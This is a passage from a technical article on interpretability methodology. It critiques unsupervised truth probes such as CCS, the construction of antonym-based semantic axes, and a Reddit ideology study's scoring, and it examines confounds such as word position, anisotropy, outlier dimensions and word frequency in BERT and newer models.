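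Their second theorem shows that for any trained probe and an arbitrary set of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss, provided the second loss term is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. To construct the new probe, they replace both of the old probe's probabilities by one minus their value wherever it disagrees with those answers. The first term stays the same because p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 only changes sign, and the corrected second term is also unchanged.

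The theorems show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. They therefore tested what training finds in practice. In one experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the language model Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes trained from 50 random seeds instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two simpler label-free methods, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation) and k-means clustering, also found the added words.

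A more realistic version added the opinion of a character named Alice, who called each review positive or negative at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice as someone who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. A classifier trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

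The names of these distractors may also be misleading. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the "Alice" probe may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking a character's belief.

Burns had already suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features besides truth, so a researcher could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. Other researchers questioned how much the consistency condition contributed to CCS's success. Scott Emmons, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, calculated from the original results that PCA on the same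 pairs of texts was 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of the success came from constructing the pairs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise notes that CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, so the researcher's choice of data provides some of the information that labels would.

Later work tried to repair the method. Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024 to group the activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately, which removes some distractors and improved accuracy in several settings. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked for the source of the variation between seeds. On Llama 2, thirty runs of CCS all reached about 99% on simple statements about cities, but on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another they ranged from 49% to 90%. Schouten and Bloem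 also found that the second term of the loss pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, which helps explain why prominent distractors win. One version of their replacement looks for the unit vector n that makes

Σᵢ (n · xᵢ⁺)(n · xᵢ⁻)

as negative as possible. The sum is strongly negative when the two members of each pair lie far out on opposite sides of zero. An exact calculation gives the answer, so there is no random start and no variation between seeds. It also returns a ranked series of further directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) that shows how strongly the pairs contrast along it. One large eigenvalue suggests that the dataset isolates a single feature, and several similar ones suggest that it does not.

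On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction captured sentiment, separating answers such as "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him", and predicted the correct answer only 53% of the time. The second direction predicted it 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run, and probably encodes truth. The new method thus revealed two candidates but ranked the wrong one first, and it would do so on every run. Finding the same direction with every seed is therefore no evidence that the direction has been named correctly.

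Other label-free methods have had similar problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that a model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing on a task built so that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model was not told about.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including some trained on labels for an easier task. When they added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features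 are less prominent to the model.

Their test on political statements is the closest to the Reddit case. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods' predictions matched political leaning better than correctness. Only ensembles, which combined many PCA directions, avoided this, and they did not solve the problem reliably on other data. Canavan and colleagues also tried Laurito's normalisation on some of their data and concluded that it did not change their overall findings. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed because people use label-free methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

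The evidence favours the critics' main point that consistency does not identify truth, and that the search often finds the most prominent contrast in the data. The Reddit search has a different objective but a similar weakness, because forums may share users due to a common country or topic. Unlike the added words "Banana" and "Shed", these distractors were in the data from the start.

### Position and syntax in BERT

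Some rival explanations have nothing to do with what a text is about. Schuster and Hegelich (2022), in *From BERT's Point of View*, examined what produces the largest differences among BERT's embeddings. They masked chosen words so that every instance started from the same representation and any differences had to come from the context. They then extracted clusters and the two main directions of variation, and tried to predict these from three simplified versions of the context: the surrounding words without their order, the parts of speech of those words in order, and the position of the masked word in the sentence alone.

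Reversing the usual probe measures how much of the variation in the embeddings a simple property explains. The usual probe tests only whether one can read a property, such as syntax, from the embeddings.

Parts of speech scored highest or tied for highest in almost all cases. Position alone often scored at least half as high, in both BERT and DeBERTa, a later model that handles position differently. In one dataset of words meaning "person", parts of speech explained 88% of the variation along BERT's two main directions. One visible cluster in that dataset contained only words followed by an apostrophe.

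Another dataset had 132,710 mentions of a climate activist in tweets from a highly polarised debate. In BERT's final layer, the cluster that stood out consisted of mentions at the end of a sentence. A researcher who knew only that the tweets were polarised could easily have mistaken it for a political camp, such as the activist's admirers or critics. Schuster and Hegelich warn that simple features often correlate with meaningful ones, which can make a model seem more sophisticated than it is.

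Averaging over a forum's comments, as in the Reddit study, reduces this risk but does not remove the effect of habits common to the whole forum. If users of one forum mostly post headlines and users of another mostly post long arguments, the word "abortion" will tend to occur in different positions and constructions in the two forums, and the averages will differ as a result. Forums that share users may also share such habits.

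### Checks before naming a subspace

The first check is to repeat the search with several seeds and compute the principal angles between all pairs of runs. Hofmann and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for each year, so such a study already produces many models to compare. To find the directions the runs share, one can average their projection matrices. For a run whose axes form the columns of B, this matrix is BBᵀ. A direction that lies in every subspace has an eigenvalue of 1 in the average, and one that lies in a tenth of them and is at right angles to the rest has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Only directions with eigenvalues near 1 are good candidates for a name.

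The size of the subspace also needs checking, because it often depends on a rule of thumb. If a search that keeps 6 dimensions and one that keeps 17 found the same thing, the smaller subspace should lie almost entirely inside the larger, and all six principal angles between them should be close to zero. If they are not, the choice of size has changed what the subspace contains.

The researcher should also write down rival names before looking at any words or plots. Plausible descriptions come too easily afterwards. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, some features still received descriptions with high scores, although few of the features reappeared across seeds. For the Reddit subspace, the list might look like this:

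| Possible name | What to measure for each forum |
|---|---|
| Ideology | Political leaning, as rated by people who have not seen the subspace |
| Topic or region | The subject or country the forum covers |
| Position | Where in the sentence the term usually occurs |
| Syntax | The parts of speech that usually surround the term |
| Style | Comment length and the share of links and quotations |

A reversed probe can then measure how much of the variation in the subspace each property predicts in held-out forums. Rotating the axes does not change the total over all coordinates. Running the same test on shuffled measurements gives the score expected by chance, much as control tasks do for ordinary probes. If ideology and region predict the subspace equally well, the researcher needs forums that share an ideology but differ in region, such as socialist forums in Britain and the United States.

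## Semantic probing: choosing the words and building the axes

A semantic probe compares a subspace with contrasts whose meaning is known, such as moral versus immoral. The researcher has to choose words to represent each contrast, and this choice can change the result.

### The word pairs in the Reddit study

Hofmann and colleagues took their contrasts from AntSyn, a dataset of antonyms and synonyms that gives each word's part of speech. For each antonym, they averaged its BERT embeddings across all subreddits for each year. They kept only pairs in which both words occurred at least 100 times in every year, because an average over a few comments mostly reflects those particular comments. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of occurrences, so with 100 it is about a tenth as large as with one. Because the threshold applies to every year, all seven years also have the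 same pairs. But it excludes words that became common only later, since the early years have fewer comments (6.3 million in 2013, compared with 46.6 million in 2019) and so largely determine which words meet the threshold.

AntSyn often lists several opposites for one word. It pairs "conventional" with "unconventional" but also with "nuclear", a contrast that makes sense mainly for weapons. To keep the more general pair, Hofmann and colleagues accepted a pair only if each word was the other's nearest neighbour, which left 972 pairs. A word has only one nearest neighbour, so this rule also stops a common word from appearing in many pairs.

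The main strength of this recipe is that nobody picked the pairs for their political relevance. They include "north" and "south" as well as "immoral" and "moral", so the selection alone would not make the subspace look political. The choice of dataset is harder to assess, because Hofmann and colleagues report that AntSyn worked best for their purpose of the three sources they tried, but do not say how they judged this. If they preferred the dataset that gave the most political-looking results, the choice favoured their conclusion.

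### Why opposites lie close together

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. Replacing "small" with "big" in "They live in a small house" gives an equally natural sentence. This interchangeability is why models have difficulty distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, according to *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016), one of the two papers that Hofmann and colleagues cite for AntSyn. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that in GloVe, an older model with one fixed vector per word, the nearest words to "small" include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big".

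The problem persists in newer models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared word pairs at early, middle and final layers and found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether two words were synonyms or antonyms. Trained probes could recover the relation, so the models do encode the difference.

An embedding near "big" is therefore likely to be near "small" too, and its distance from either word says little about size. The usual remedy is a semantic axis, the difference between the two vectors. If p is the embedding of "big" and q that of "small", the axis is a = p − q, and the position of another word w along it is

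(w · a) / ‖a‖.

The subtraction cancels what the two words share, such as being adjectives that describe houses, and leaves what distinguishes them.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, tested how much the subtraction contributes. They projected GloVe vectors for animals, cities, sports and other categories onto axes for features such as size and danger, and compared the positions with people's ratings. Across 52 pairs of category and feature, the median correlation was .47. It fell to .18 when they projected onto only the "more" end of each scale (such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge"), and to zero with only the "less" end.

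But subtracting two nearby vectors also magnifies errors. Suppose the true positions of "big" and "small" are (10, 1) and (10, −1), so the axis is (0, 2). If random error moves the words to (10.5, 1) and (9.5, −1), each word's direction changes by less than half a degree, but the axis becomes (1, 2), a turn of about 27 degrees.

### One pair or several

Averaging over several pairs reduces this error. With ten pairs and independent errors of the same size, the axis in the example would typically turn by about 9 degrees. The average also dilutes the peculiarities of individual words. For m pairs, the axis is

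a = (1/m) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = p̄ − q̄,

where p̄ and q̄ are the averages of the words at each end. The right-hand side shows that it makes no difference which word is paired with which. It also means that a researcher can use two lists of words without matching them up.

Grand and colleagues used three words at each end and averaged all nine possible differences, which gives the same p̄ − q̄. The nine differences varied considerably in direction. The cosine similarity between each difference and the mean of the other eight averaged .533, an angle of nearly 58 degrees, and this overstates their agreement because each difference shares a word with four of the others. The differences for one feature still pointed in a roughly common direction, since their average similarity to the mean difference for another feature was only .095.

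A sensible-looking axis may work for one kind of word but fail for another. The gender axis ordered first names almost as people did (r = .94), but the cost axis's ordering of cities had a weak negative correlation with people's ordering (r = −.15).

### How the choice of words changes the result

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of such words, often called seeds, from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. They then considered how a scholar might test whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. Using embeddings trained on reviews of romances and of history and biography, they measured how close various lists of "female" words lay to a set of unpleasant words. Depending on the list, the difference between the genres ranged from not significant to large. The lists were all labelled "female" but described quite different groups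 of women. One began with "woman", "women" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third included "nanny" and "socialite".

Some lists already contained the association they were used to measure. A list for domestic work included "mom", which would link domestic work to women whatever the texts contained, and a list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Antoniak and Mimno also cite earlier findings that the seeds' frequency and part of speech affect the measurement.

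Pairing matters if the axis is instead built by finding the direction in which the two words of each pair vary most around their midpoint. With ordinary gender pairs such as "man" and "woman", one direction explained much more of the variation than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, it no longer did. With words for social class, the top direction explained more of the variation after shuffling than before. Using the difference between the two averages avoids this instability.

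The word lists at the two ends of an axis also need to be distinct. In artificially generated lists, the more similar the two lists were, the less variation the resulting axis explained (r = −.67). van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and reproduced most of the findings, but this trend almost disappeared or slightly reversed in the book reviews. In all their corpora, however, an axis built from similar lists separated those lists less well.

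This is a reason to be cautious about the nearest-neighbour rule in the Reddit study. The rule removes odd contrasts such as "conventional" and "nuclear", but it favours words that lie close together, whose difference is most sensitive to error. Hofmann and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their score adds up how far the two words project into the subspace rather than using their difference. Anyone who turns the same 972 pairs into axes should test them first.

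### Choosing contexts and leaving words out

Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, looked for sentences in which opposites are not interchangeable. "The mouse was so ___ that it fitted into a thimble" would be a good context for "small", but "They live in a ___ house" would not. They took groups of similar adjectives and their opposites from WordNet, a database of word relations, and collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective. They hid the adjective and had BERT estimate the probability of its synonyms and antonyms in the gap. They discarded sentences in which the antonyms were more probable on average, and from the rest kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable.

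To test an axis, they removed one adjective, built the axis from the remaining words, and checked whether the missing adjective fell on the correct side. They repeated this for every adjective and averaged the cosine similarities for each end, counting a similarity as positive when the word lay on its own side. An axis was consistent if both averages were above zero. They started with 723 axes:

| Embeddings | Average consistency | Consistent axes |
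|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .101 | 503 |
| BERT, random contexts | .084 | 393 |
| BERT, random contexts, standardised | .111 | 468 |
| BERT, chosen contexts | .101 | 436 |
| BERT, chosen contexts, standardised | .133 | 512 |

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both steps and the choice of contexts helped, but BERT with random contexts did worse than the much older GloVe. Even the best method left about 200 axes inconsistent. Axes for compass directions, such as east and west, often failed, and BERT also had trouble separating "lower-class" from "upper-class", a contrast that might be useful in a study of political language.

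Standardising the embeddings divides each coordinate by a different number, which changes the angles between vectors. A subspace found in the original embeddings then no longer fits the standardised ones, so a researcher who wants to probe it must either standardise before searching for the subspace or leave the axes unscaled.

The source of the sentences also matters. Lucy and colleagues used Wikipedia because they wanted to compare extreme online communities with ordinary usage. Hofmann and colleagues averaged over the subreddits themselves, so their contrasts reflect how words are used in political discussion. Their method uses all contexts, including those where either opposite would fit.

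Even a consistent axis measures association, which is broader than description. Lucy and colleagues found that health occupations lay close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people. Similarly, "immigrants" might lie towards "criminal" in texts that argue against calling them criminals.

### Correcting an axis with human ratings

An axis can also be improved by adjusting it to order words as people rate them. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, compared ordinary axes with axes fitted only to ratings and with a combination of the two. The combined method gives the seed words extreme artificial ratings and adds a penalty when the axis moves away from its original direction. The table shows how often each axis put two words in the same order as the raters did (guessing gives about .5), using the object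 features from Grand and colleagues.

| Embeddings | Seed words only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .64 | .54 | .80 |
| BERT (large version) | .64 | .51 | .71 |
| RoBERTa, a variant of BERT | .57 | .51 | .69 |

Ratings alone hardly helped because many different axes fit them perfectly. A GloVe axis has 300 adjustable numbers, but most categories had only 50 rated words. Even when Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings, they could find an axis that fit perfectly every time.

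The combination helped most where the original axis was poor. It raised accuracy by 27.3 percentage points for the worst fifth of the tests and by 1.7 for the best fifth. For formality and complexity, where the seed words already worked well, it mostly did not help.

This correction suits features such as size, on which people largely agree. It is riskier for political contrasts, because the raters' own political views would influence the axis. Erk and Apidianaki note that social scientists cannot take such ratings at face value. Ratings used to build an axis also cannot be independent evidence of what it measures.

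### Axes in larger models: "Persona Perspectives"

Averaged word pairs also work in larger language models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes from ten antonym pairs each and compared the positions of 360 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In two Llama models, the correlations ranged from above .3 to above .8 across axes. The axes also overlapped. Three directions accounted for more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger. If the 32 axes were unrelated and of equal length, three would account for about 9%. A subspace that captures "good" and "bad" will therefore probably also seem to capture several related contrasts, and these are not separate findings.

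Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, used the same method to study whether axes change when a model adopts a political viewpoint. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat, as a conservative Republican or as a helpful assistant, and also ran it with no instruction. In each condition, they represented 9,493 common words by placing each word in five short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaging the last-token activations. They also built 33 axes in each condition, using ten pairs for each axis. Their main results come from layer 24 of 32, because the differences between personas appeared only from about halfway through the model.

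Without an instruction, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (r = .02). Words closer to "liberal" were closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = .75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = .79). The angle between the axes also changed, with a cosine similarity between the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes of .39 under the liberal persona and −.47 under the conservative one. Less obvious contrasts shifted too. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" only under the liberal persona, and "hard" aligned more closely with "strong" under the conservative persona.

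Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether these changes resemble real political language by training separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million words for each side. Like GloVe, word2vec uses fixed vectors. These models needed more seed words, with a median of 34 pairs per axis. For each of the 528 possible pairs of axes, the researchers subtracted the conservative cosine similarity from the liberal one. These differences correlated at .67 with those in Llama 3.1 8B, and at .64 on average across eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

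That is good evidence that the personas partly reproduce partisan usage, although the exact figure may be somewhat inflated. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the word2vec settings after trying several. The liberal–conservative axis, which changed by far the most, appears in 32 of the 528 pairs and may account for much of the correlation.

The changes also affected the model's answers. Pushing its activations along one axis altered its judgements on others. The active persona's axes predicted these side effects better than the opposite persona's did, with correlations of .59 against .44 for the liberal persona and .74 against .57 for the conservative one.

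Fixed probes also gave different results when the persona changed. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements without a persona. On similar statements, the probes mostly remained accurate under both a liberal and a conservative persona. But their median probability that a controversial conservative action was morally acceptable was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

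An axis therefore depends on the context in which it is built. Hofmann and colleagues averaged over all subreddits, which provides a common standard for comparing forums but hides any difference in how the left and the right use "moral" and "immoral". Building a separate axis for each camp would reveal that difference.

### A rule for choosing pairs

The researcher should choose the contrasts before looking at the subspace, ideally from a list compiled for another purpose. Each end of a contrast needs several words, and about ten is reasonable. The words should be common in the texts under study, and the two ends should match in frequency and part of speech. The researcher should discard any axis that fails the leave-one-out test, and should not interpret a result that disappears with a second set of words for the same contrast.

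The list should also include contrasts that ought not to matter, such as "thick" and "thin" for a political subspace. If the subspace captures "thick" and "thin" as strongly as "moral" and "immoral", there is no reason to call it moral. These words must be as frequent as the others, and their axis must pass the same test, because an axis that measures nothing will look irrelevant to any subspace. "East" and "west" would be a poor choice for this reason.

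## Semantic probing: scoring which contrasts a subspace captures

The researcher then scores how strongly the subspace captures each word pair. Hofmann and colleagues projected both words of a pair into the ideological subspace and added the lengths of the two projections. The highest-scoring pairs were mostly abstract and often related to politics or morality. But the score doesn't depend on how far apart the projections are, so a pair can score highly even if the subspace hardly distinguishes its two words.

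### The pair score and its results

Let p and q be the average embeddings of the two words, and p* and q* their projections into the subspace. The score is

s = ‖p*‖ + ‖q*‖.

Each year has its own subspace, so every pair has seven scores, one for each year from 2013 to 2019.

To find out what the high-scoring pairs have in common, Hofmann and colleagues used word ratings that other researchers had collected from the public. The ratings cover concreteness (how far a word refers to something one can perceive), morality, and affect, or emotional tone. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the ratings of the two words in each pair, then compared these averages between the 100 highest-scoring and the 100 lowest-scoring pairs.

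| Year | Concreteness, top 100 | Concreteness, bottom 100 | Morality, top 100 | Morality, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | .262 | .423 | .116 | .113 |
| 2014 | .307 | .389 | .126 | .111 |
| 2015 | .298 | .443 | .128 | .096 |
| 2016 | .301 | .487 | .124 | .100 |
| 2017 | .292 | .383 | .118 | .106 |
| 2018 | .283 | .370 | .123 | .100 |
| 2019 | .286 | .405 | .122 | .099 |
| Mean | .290 | .414 | .122 | .104 |

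The top pairs were less concrete and more related to morality in all seven years, although the difference in morality ratings almost vanished in 2013. A high morality rating means that a word is closely connected with moral questions, so "immoral" can have one too.

The agreement between years is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven comparisons use the same 972 pairs, ratings and pretrained BERT. A word with a long vector in BERT tends to have a long projection every year, whichever subspace the search finds.

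Hofmann and colleagues conclude that differences in framing are related to abstract meanings and "moral-like reasoning". They acknowledge that political language in general tends to be abstract, so the link to abstractness is not specific to ideology. The link to moral-like reasoning fits earlier research on how central moral judgements are to political ideology.

They found no clear trend for affect but do not show the figures. Averaging the two ratings in each pair may have hidden a trend. Suppose people rate how pleasant words are from 1 to 9, and give "happy" an 8, "unhappy" a 2, and "north" and "south" a 5 each. Both pairs average 5, although only the first contrasts good with bad. The difference between the two ratings, which is 6 for the first pair and 0 for the second, would be a better test of whether the subspace captures evaluation.

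The paper also lists the four highest and four lowest pairs for each year and part of speech. The table shows a selection.

| | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | autocratic/democratic, biased/impartial, immoral/moral | north/south, first/second, happy/unhappy |
| Nouns | patriot/traitor, barbarism/culture, client/server | husband/wife, afternoon/morning, defeat/victory |
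| Verbs | criminalize/decriminalize, dehumanize/humanize, plummet/skyrocket | lock/unlock, guess/know, hate/love |

Many of the pairs fit the conclusion that the subspace encodes "abstract evaluative categories". The pair "autocratic" and "democratic" was among the top four adjective pairs in four of the seven years, and "biased" and "impartial" was in three.

There are also many exceptions. "Plummet" and "skyrocket" were among the top four verb pairs every year from 2013 to 2016, and "client" and "server" were among the top noun pairs in 2019. Neither pair is moral or particularly evaluative. "Happy" and "unhappy" were among the lowest adjective pairs in two years, as were "hate" and "love" among the verbs, though both contrasts are strongly evaluative. "Agree" and "disagree", which Hofmann and colleagues give as an example of an evaluative pair, were at the top in 2015 but at the bottom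 in 2019.

We can explain some of the exceptions after the fact. For instance, people describe prices and crime rates as plummeting or skyrocketing in political arguments. But we could find a similar explanation for almost any pair, so we need to examine the score itself more closely.

### Why a sum of lengths is not a contrast

Hofmann and colleagues do not examine how their score behaves, but one can work it out from the formula. Here are two invented pairs in a two-dimensional subspace:

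| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First word | (3, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| Second word | (3, −0.2) | (−1, −1) |
| Sum of the two lengths | 6.01 | 2.83 |
| Distance between the words | 0.4 | 2.83 |
| Sum after subtracting the mean | 3.03 | 3.81 |
| Distance after subtracting the mean | 0.4 | 2.83 |

Pair A scores more than twice as high as pair B, even though its two words are almost in the same place. The subspace captures the large first coordinate they share but barely separates them. In pair B, the words lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the subspace captures the contrast well.

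The last two rows show the results after we subtract the mean of the four points, (1.5, 0), from each point. This moves the origin to the centre of the data without changing the distances between points, but it changes the sums so much that pair B now ranks first. How strongly a subspace separates "moral" from "immoral" should not depend on where the origin is.

An exact identity shows how the shared part and the contrast enter the score. For any two vectors,

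‖p*‖² + ‖q*‖² = ½‖p* + q*‖² + ½‖p* − q*‖².

The first term on the right reflects what the two words have in common, and the second reflects their difference. For pair A, the shared part contributes 18 of the total 18.08, and the difference contributes 0.08. For pair B, the entire total of 4 comes from the difference. The study adds lengths rather than squared lengths, but the two versions behave similarly when the projections are about equally long.

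The nearest-neighbour rule for choosing pairs makes this problem worse, because it favours words that lie close together. For such pairs, the shared part is likely to be much larger than the difference, so the ranking will mostly reflect the shared part.

The score is still useful because a long projection indicates that the subspace retains a large part of a word's vector, and because adding two lengths avoids the magnified errors from subtracting two nearby vectors. The results could therefore mean that the subspace responds strongly to moral and political vocabulary, provided the projections are not long for some unrelated reason. This is a weaker conclusion than saying that the subspace separates "moral" from "immoral" or "biased" from "impartial".

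### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

One such reason is anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of randomly chosen words, which is near zero if the directions are evenly spread. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an average of .506 in the second-to-last layer of BERT. Embeddings in that layer typically share a large common component, and a subspace that contains part of it gives nearly every word a long projection.

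Anisotropy makes raw similarities hard to interpret. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a model in which two random words have a similarity of .99. A word whose embeddings in different sentences have an average similarity of .95 can seem barely affected by context, but those embeddings are less similar to each other than random words are. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the similarity between random words. Projection lengths need the same kind of comparison, because a length of 6 means little if most words have a length of about 6.

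Much of the anisotropy comes from outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with extreme values. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) notes that a common definition requires values more than three or five times the standard deviation of all dimensions, and that a space can be anisotropic without any coordinate meeting it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one of the 768 coordinates in BERT's second-to-last layer accounted for 88% of the expected cosine similarity. Without it, similarities computed from the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

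Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that coordinate 557 was an outlier in the base version of BERT, with the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors they examined. It contributed more than any other coordinate to a classifier that predicted a word's position in the sentence. They also trained two versions of RoBERTa from scratch, and the one without position information developed no such outliers. Setting the outliers to zero made the embedding spaces of BERT and RoBERTa nearly isotropic and slightly improved performance on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

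A small calculation shows how an outlier can distort the pair score. Suppose a subspace has one outlier coordinate and one informative coordinate:

| Word | Outlier coordinate | Informative coordinate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10.05 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 10.20 |
| Third | 10.5 | 1 | 10.55 |

The second word's informative coordinate is twice as large as the first word's, but this adds only 0.15 to its vector's length. A 5% increase in the outlier coordinate adds 0.5. A ranking by length would therefore depend mostly on the outlier coordinate, which in BERT may reflect position more than meaning.

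It is not known whether the ideological subspace contains much of coordinate 557. The search may favour directions with large values, because its sparsity penalty depends on the size of the network's weights, and a coordinate that varies widely needs only small weights to influence the predictions. To measure the overlap, a researcher can project the vector with a 1 in position 557 and zeros elsewhere onto the subspace. The squared length of the projection is the fraction of that coordinate's direction that lies in the subspace.

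### Word frequency and the length of an average

Rare words tend to have longer vectors in BERT. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the length of the fixed vector that BERT assigns to each word before processing its context. The average length was 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and rose steadily to 1.45 for the rarest group.

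The Reddit study used averages of contextualized embeddings, and averaging produces a frequency effect of its own. The more a word's embeddings vary with context, the shorter their average. Suppose a word occurs twice, with the embeddings (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. If another word has the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), also of length 5, their average is (3.5, 3.5), which has a length of about 4.95.

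Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, express this as

Q = M + V,

where Q is the average squared length of a word's embeddings, M the squared length of their average, and V their variance around it. In BERT's middle layers, Q is nearly the same for all words, because a step called layer normalisation rescales each embedding. A word with a large V must therefore have a small M. These are some of their figures for the sixth layer of the base version of BERT, using sentences from a collection of books:

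| Word | Occurrences | M | V | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had | 56,623 | 245.7 | 209.1 | 454.8 |
| once | 5,022 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 494.1 |
| six | 1,302 | 287.6 | 191.6 | 479.2 |
| winked | 229 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 485.6 |
| immigration | 17 | 374.0 | 111.3 | 485.3 |
| anarchy | 12 | 391.3 | 93.4 | 484.7 |

Frequent words occur in more varied contexts, so their average vectors tend to be shorter. The average vector of "anarchy" is about 28% longer than that of "once" (√(391.3 ÷ 239.9) ≈ 1.28). Even if a subspace had nothing to do with the meaning of either word, we would expect the projection of "anarchy" onto it to be longer by roughly that proportion.

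One of the Reddit study's top noun pairs is "anarchy" and "government". More generally, many of the high-scoring words, such as "autocratic", "decriminalize" and "plummet", are much rarer than the everyday words in many low-scoring pairs, such as "first", "more", "morning", "know" and "keep". There are exceptions, as "prefix" and "suffix" scored low and "difficult" and "easy" scored high. Still, the pattern is close enough to a word-frequency effect that researchers would need to rule one out before attributing the ranking to ideology. Such an effect would also help explain the high scores of "plummet" and "skyrocket".

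This does not show that frequency produced the results for concreteness and morality. Frequency could explain them only if the top and bottom pairs differed in frequency and the ratings varied with frequency in the right direction, and Hofmann and colleagues report neither. Rare words may also have shorter vectors because BERT splits many of them into pieces. The study averages the pieces of its political terms. If it did the same for the antonyms, averaging would shorten the vectors of the split words, because the average of several vectors is never longer than their average length.

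The direction of the frequency effect can also differ between models. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that in multilingual BERT, rare words lie near the origin and frequent words lie further away. A correction designed for one model may therefore worsen the effect in another.

### The same problem in newer models

Extreme values are still common in recent language models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent versions of open models. They counted a value as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector. The largest value in each model ranged from little more than 100 to almost 700,000, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

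Massive activations differ somewhat from the outlier dimensions in BERT. They typically occur at one position in the text and hardly change between inputs, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). Researchers can often avoid them by not taking a word's embedding from that position. The paper also mentions a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers avoided the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm, so not every large model has this problem.

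Outlier dimensions have extreme values for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found them in the last layer of many modern models and found that they help predict frequent words. A last-layer subspace that contains one may therefore encode something about word frequency. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared nineteen text encoders and found that a few dominant coordinates caused the differences between similarity measures. It is therefore worth checking the largest coordinates before applying the pair score to a newer model.

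### Measuring the share of the difference

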